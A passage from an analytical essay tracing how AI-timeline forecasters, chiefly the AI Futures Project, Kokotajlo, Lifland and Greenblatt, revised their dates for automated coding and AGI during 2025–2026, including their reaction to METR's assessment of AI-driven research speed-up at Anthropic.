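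Patel (2026) doesn't extend the argument to all work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and doesn't see such gains. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they learn poorly, and he still thinks it is wrong to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. The reader's experience is therefore good evidence about office work but weaker evidence about AI research, where companies can build their tools and experiments around what models do well.

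Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, could see the same results and still has a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026), he says the main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", a runaway process in which AI keeps improving AI software on a fixed supply of chips. This process would continue for many orders of magnitude and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives it a 10% to 20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

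Erdil expects AI to keep improving in the meantime. By next year he expects it to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If models do all of this in 2027, they will only have matched his expectations, and he need not change his median for full automation. A measurement of how far AI systems can improve algorithms without more chips would be much better evidence for either side.

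## What forecasters who follow the trends did in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts largely on METR's time horizon and similar measures, and publishes its revisions with reasons. Its record can show how far people who trust trend lines move their dates when new models match those trends.

The revisions concern several milestones, whose dates can be years apart:

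- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's tables call this AGI.

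### Later dates in a year of steady growth

Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028. One reader attributed the change to Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, two very large models released that month. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* quotes Kokotajlo as saying he had many reasons, but mainly an argument by his colleagues Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. They argued that after AI masters the benchmarks, it will still need time to close the gaps between benchmarks and real work. He thought this argument probably convinced him because events such as the slowdown in pretraining had shaped his intuitions, so the big new models may have mattered indirectly.

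That spring, a reader asked Kokotajlo whether METR's first time-horizon results had changed his estimate again. He said he would wait until the summer. If the trend was already speeding up, that would be clear by then, and his timelines would shorten.

Instead, his timelines got longer. By August, after a conversation with Greenblatt, his median was the end of 2029. He broadly agreed with the revision Greenblatt had made after GPT-5. In November he said "around 2030", because things were going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, and in January 2026 his median was December 2030.

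The project treats a forecast that gives only a year as meaning the middle of that year. By that convention, Kokotajlo's median became almost three and a half years later over twelve months, and the wait he expected nearly doubled, from about two and a half years to about five. METR's time horizon had grown at least as fast as its long-run trend, but he had expected much faster growth.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened, and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and data from later in 2026 also raised the overall estimate to about 75%. For someone who had expected the scenario's pace, a year of progress that matched METR's trend line was slower than expected.

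### A new model, and a mode mistaken for a median

Lifland's dates also moved later in 2025, mostly because of his team's work on its forecasting models. His median for AGI was 2031 in April. In July he moved it to 2033, after the team corrected its model and evidence emerged that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from the model's replacement, the AI Futures Model.

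The team published the new model on 31 December 2025. Its forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old model's, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. This change was one of the largest in the record, and no release prompted it.

The forecasters' medians hardly moved when the model came out. Lifland had already seen its early results, and he had never fully trusted the previous model. In April 2025, two versions of that previous model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than Automated Coder, but his own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete.

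Several newspapers reported a much larger shift toward later dates. The AI Futures Project replied in January that the newspapers had compared its old mode, the single most likely year, with its new median. Some had also mistaken results based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's view. In a note added to the foreword of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

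A forecast's mode and median can easily differ by years. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in every later year. The mode is 2027, but the total reaches 50% only in late 2029. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Measuring from his earlier mode instead overstates the change by a year. The team accepted some of the blame for the confusion because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

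### April 2026: a faster doubling time

Three months later the estimates moved back toward earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. METR's re-estimated horizons grew faster than its original ones, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. The update also mentions evidence beyond benchmarks, such as the revenue of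 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which had passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release.

A rough extrapolation can separate the effect of the new doubling time from that of the new target. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so its 80% horizon was probably around 2.4 hours. Going from there to three working years, or about 6,000 hours, takes 11.3 doublings. Shortening each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 saves 17 months, and lowering the target to one working year saves another 6. The total of 23 months is more than the 18 months by which Kokotajlo's median moved, because his model is more complicated, but most of the change probably came from the shorter doubling time.

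The new models were on trend but still moved the estimates. A doubling time of 5.5 months is between the seven months of METR's original trend line and the four months seen since 2024, which suggests that the team had been unsure which line to trust. Models that landed on the faster line were evidence against the slower one. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose estimates had been more conservative, says the *AI 2027* forecasters drifted towards its position during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" in early 2026.

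### August 2026: three methods and nearly the same date

In August the AI Futures Project reported that its timeline estimates had shortened only slightly, but that it was somewhat more confident in them. It had been unhappy relying on time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, so it added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift.

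The uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI currently made programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that a company would have an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20x. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028, nearly the same as his April estimate. The revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates.

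April to August is the closest this record comes to a test of the no-news argument. Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 all came out in those months, and all were within about two months of Epoch AI's trend line. The estimates barely moved, as they should if the argument is right.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for all of them. The team acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also looked at the simple uplift model's results before he set his own inputs.

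In surveys, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 1.25x with a model from September 2025 and at 4x with Mythos Preview. The team calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from these estimates, after correcting for Mythos Preview's unusually high score. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time and a lower starting uplift, partly because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If he had used 4x and 3.5 months, the same formula would have given a much earlier date, May 2027.

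### November 2026: METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team from METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team had access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free.

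METR's main public measurement was progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including models the company hadn't released. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports growth of about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other companies' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR said this might be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR settled on "around twice" the old rate for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.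 It is unclear whether the same holds for messier work, and Naam's comparison of benchmark scores with results inside companies gives a reason for doubt.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

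Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to weigh it.

### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Now they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's assessment was the most important of several reasons for the change.

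They inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The figure matches what METR's estimates give if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Making AI progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. In August the team had cited Greenblatt's private estimate that AI multiplied research labour by 1.7. By his formula for converting labour into progress, that makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Making it 1.7 times as fast would take about 3.7 times the labour, and Cotra, who allows for ideas getting harder to find, estimates that it would take far more.

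The new figure was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the team had described since 2025 as too fast. It was also far outside what the team's model had predicted less than three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

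| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", or judgment about what to try, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
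| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method is the most vulnerable to error. It treats METR's uncertain estimate as fact, and with Kokotajlo's assumptions it discards more than 96% of the simulations. The rest have unusual settings, and many probably reach the speed-up too suddenly. When the team also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted arrival moved later. The other methods don't depend on the simulations, but most use data from the same company. The team published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and had not worked out why its model had been wrong.

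### How much of a surprise it was

Conservation of expected evidence allows a large update here. Evidence that a forecaster considered 4% likely could raise a 20% estimate to 100%.

But the forecasters observed METR's estimate of the speed-up, not the speed-up itself. Suppose someone had given a 96% chance to a speed-up of about 1.2 and a 4% chance to one of about 1.7. To become 80% confident in the higher figure, they would need evidence 96 times as likely if that figure were true as if the lower one were. METR's public measurements don't provide evidence that strong. When other companies' AI models are included, the same calculation gives a speed-up of about 1.3, which was much less unlikely under the team's model.

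The team's reaction was more reasonable than this suggests. METR's investigators saw further evidence and judged the acceleration to be real, and their judgment is some evidence even for people who can't check it. The 4% also came from a model the team had never fully trusted. A result so far outside a model's predictions is a reason to doubt the model, and anyone who doubted it should already have given the higher speed-up more than 4%.

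Zvi Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly after METR's findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, he argues that anyone who needed a major update had made a mistake earlier. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks before, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and people inside the AI companies had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to short timelines. Someone who had believed them would already have expected most of what METR found.

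He has a good case against forecasters who ignored the September figure, but a weaker one against the August forecast, which came before that system card. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but it published that judgment only in November, after seeing private data. Before then, outsiders had mainly the company's own statements and staff surveys, and it was reasonable to discount those.

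Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also stops short of the team's conclusion. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far below 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

No public release would have produced the November revision. GPT-6 Astra had landed within a point of Epoch's trend line in September. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the rate of progress, but the internal models made this reading hard to defend. In 2025, a commenter on Greenblatt's GPT-5 revision had pointed to such a gap between releases and internal progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded from the assessment that AI was closer to automating AI research than he had thought, and was also getting there faster.

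### What moved the dates

The table sorts the main revisions by cause.

| Date | Estimate | Change | Main cause given | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 to 2028 | Gaps between benchmarks and real work | Change to the model |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 to end of 2029 | Agreement with Greenblatt about progress in 2025 | New data points |
| December 2025 | Model output, full coding automation | 3 to 5 years later | Less early speed-up of AI research | Change to the model |
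| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Shorter doubling time and lower target | New data points, revised rate |
| August 2026 | Team, Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | New methods that agreed with the old one | Change to the model |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 to some time in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Evidence of another kind |

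Forecasters' dates moved less in on-trend periods than after surprises, but only if "on trend" means close to what the forecaster had expected. The estimates barely changed between April and August 2026. They moved by a year or more in April and November, when the team said that progress had beaten its expectations. The pattern does not hold if "on trend" means close to METR's published trend line. Growth in 2025 was at or above that line, but Kokotajlo's median still moved later by years because he had expected faster growth.

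Two of the largest changes, in December 2025 and November 2026, concerned how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and neither came from a release. In December 2025 the team lowered its estimate of this speed-up, and in November 2026 METR's assessment suggested that the speed-up was already large.

This is a small record from a single team, whose members work from the same data and influence one another. It has only one quiet period to compare with the surprises, so the pattern could be a coincidence. The causes also come from the forecasters' own accounts, sometimes given long afterwards. In his history of his estimates, Lifland writes that he has forgotten exactly why his median fell to 2038 by January 2024 and again to 2035 that summer.

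### Greenblatt's estimates as a comparison

Greenblatt's forecasts changed in a similar way. He lengthened his timelines in August 2025, then argued in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027 was unlikely to come true. By spring 2026 he had shortened his timelines again, mostly in February.

One cause was that he had underestimated AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected it to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought it was about 20 times as long. He had also expected progress in 2026 to be slower than in 2025, and now expected it to be faster. But he found that AI systems still had poor judgment in many areas and that their judgment was improving much more slowly. Redwood Research gives his median for "AI R&D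 parity" as early 2031. This is the point at which a company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020.

His probability of full automation by the end of 2028 fell from about 25% to 15%, then recovered to around 26%. These changes are modest by Foster and Stine's measure and don't suggest that he overreacts to news. The squares of the two changes add up to 0.022, compared with an expected total of about 0.19 for a forecast that starts at 25% and runs until the question resolves.

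Greenblatt is not an independent check on the team. He co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, and Kokotajlo's August 2025 revision followed a conversation with him. His expectations for 2026 were also wrong in the same direction as the team's. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

When Greenblatt revised his timelines in the spring, superexponential growth had begun on easily checked software tasks somewhat earlier than his median guess. But he noted that his timelines would have become shorter even if it had begun exactly when he expected, which bears directly on the no-news argument. His timelines had been long mainly because many separate things might each turn out to be slow. When one of them happens on schedule, a forecaster can rule out the futures in which it happens very late, so the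 estimated date moves earlier even though nothing surprising has happened.
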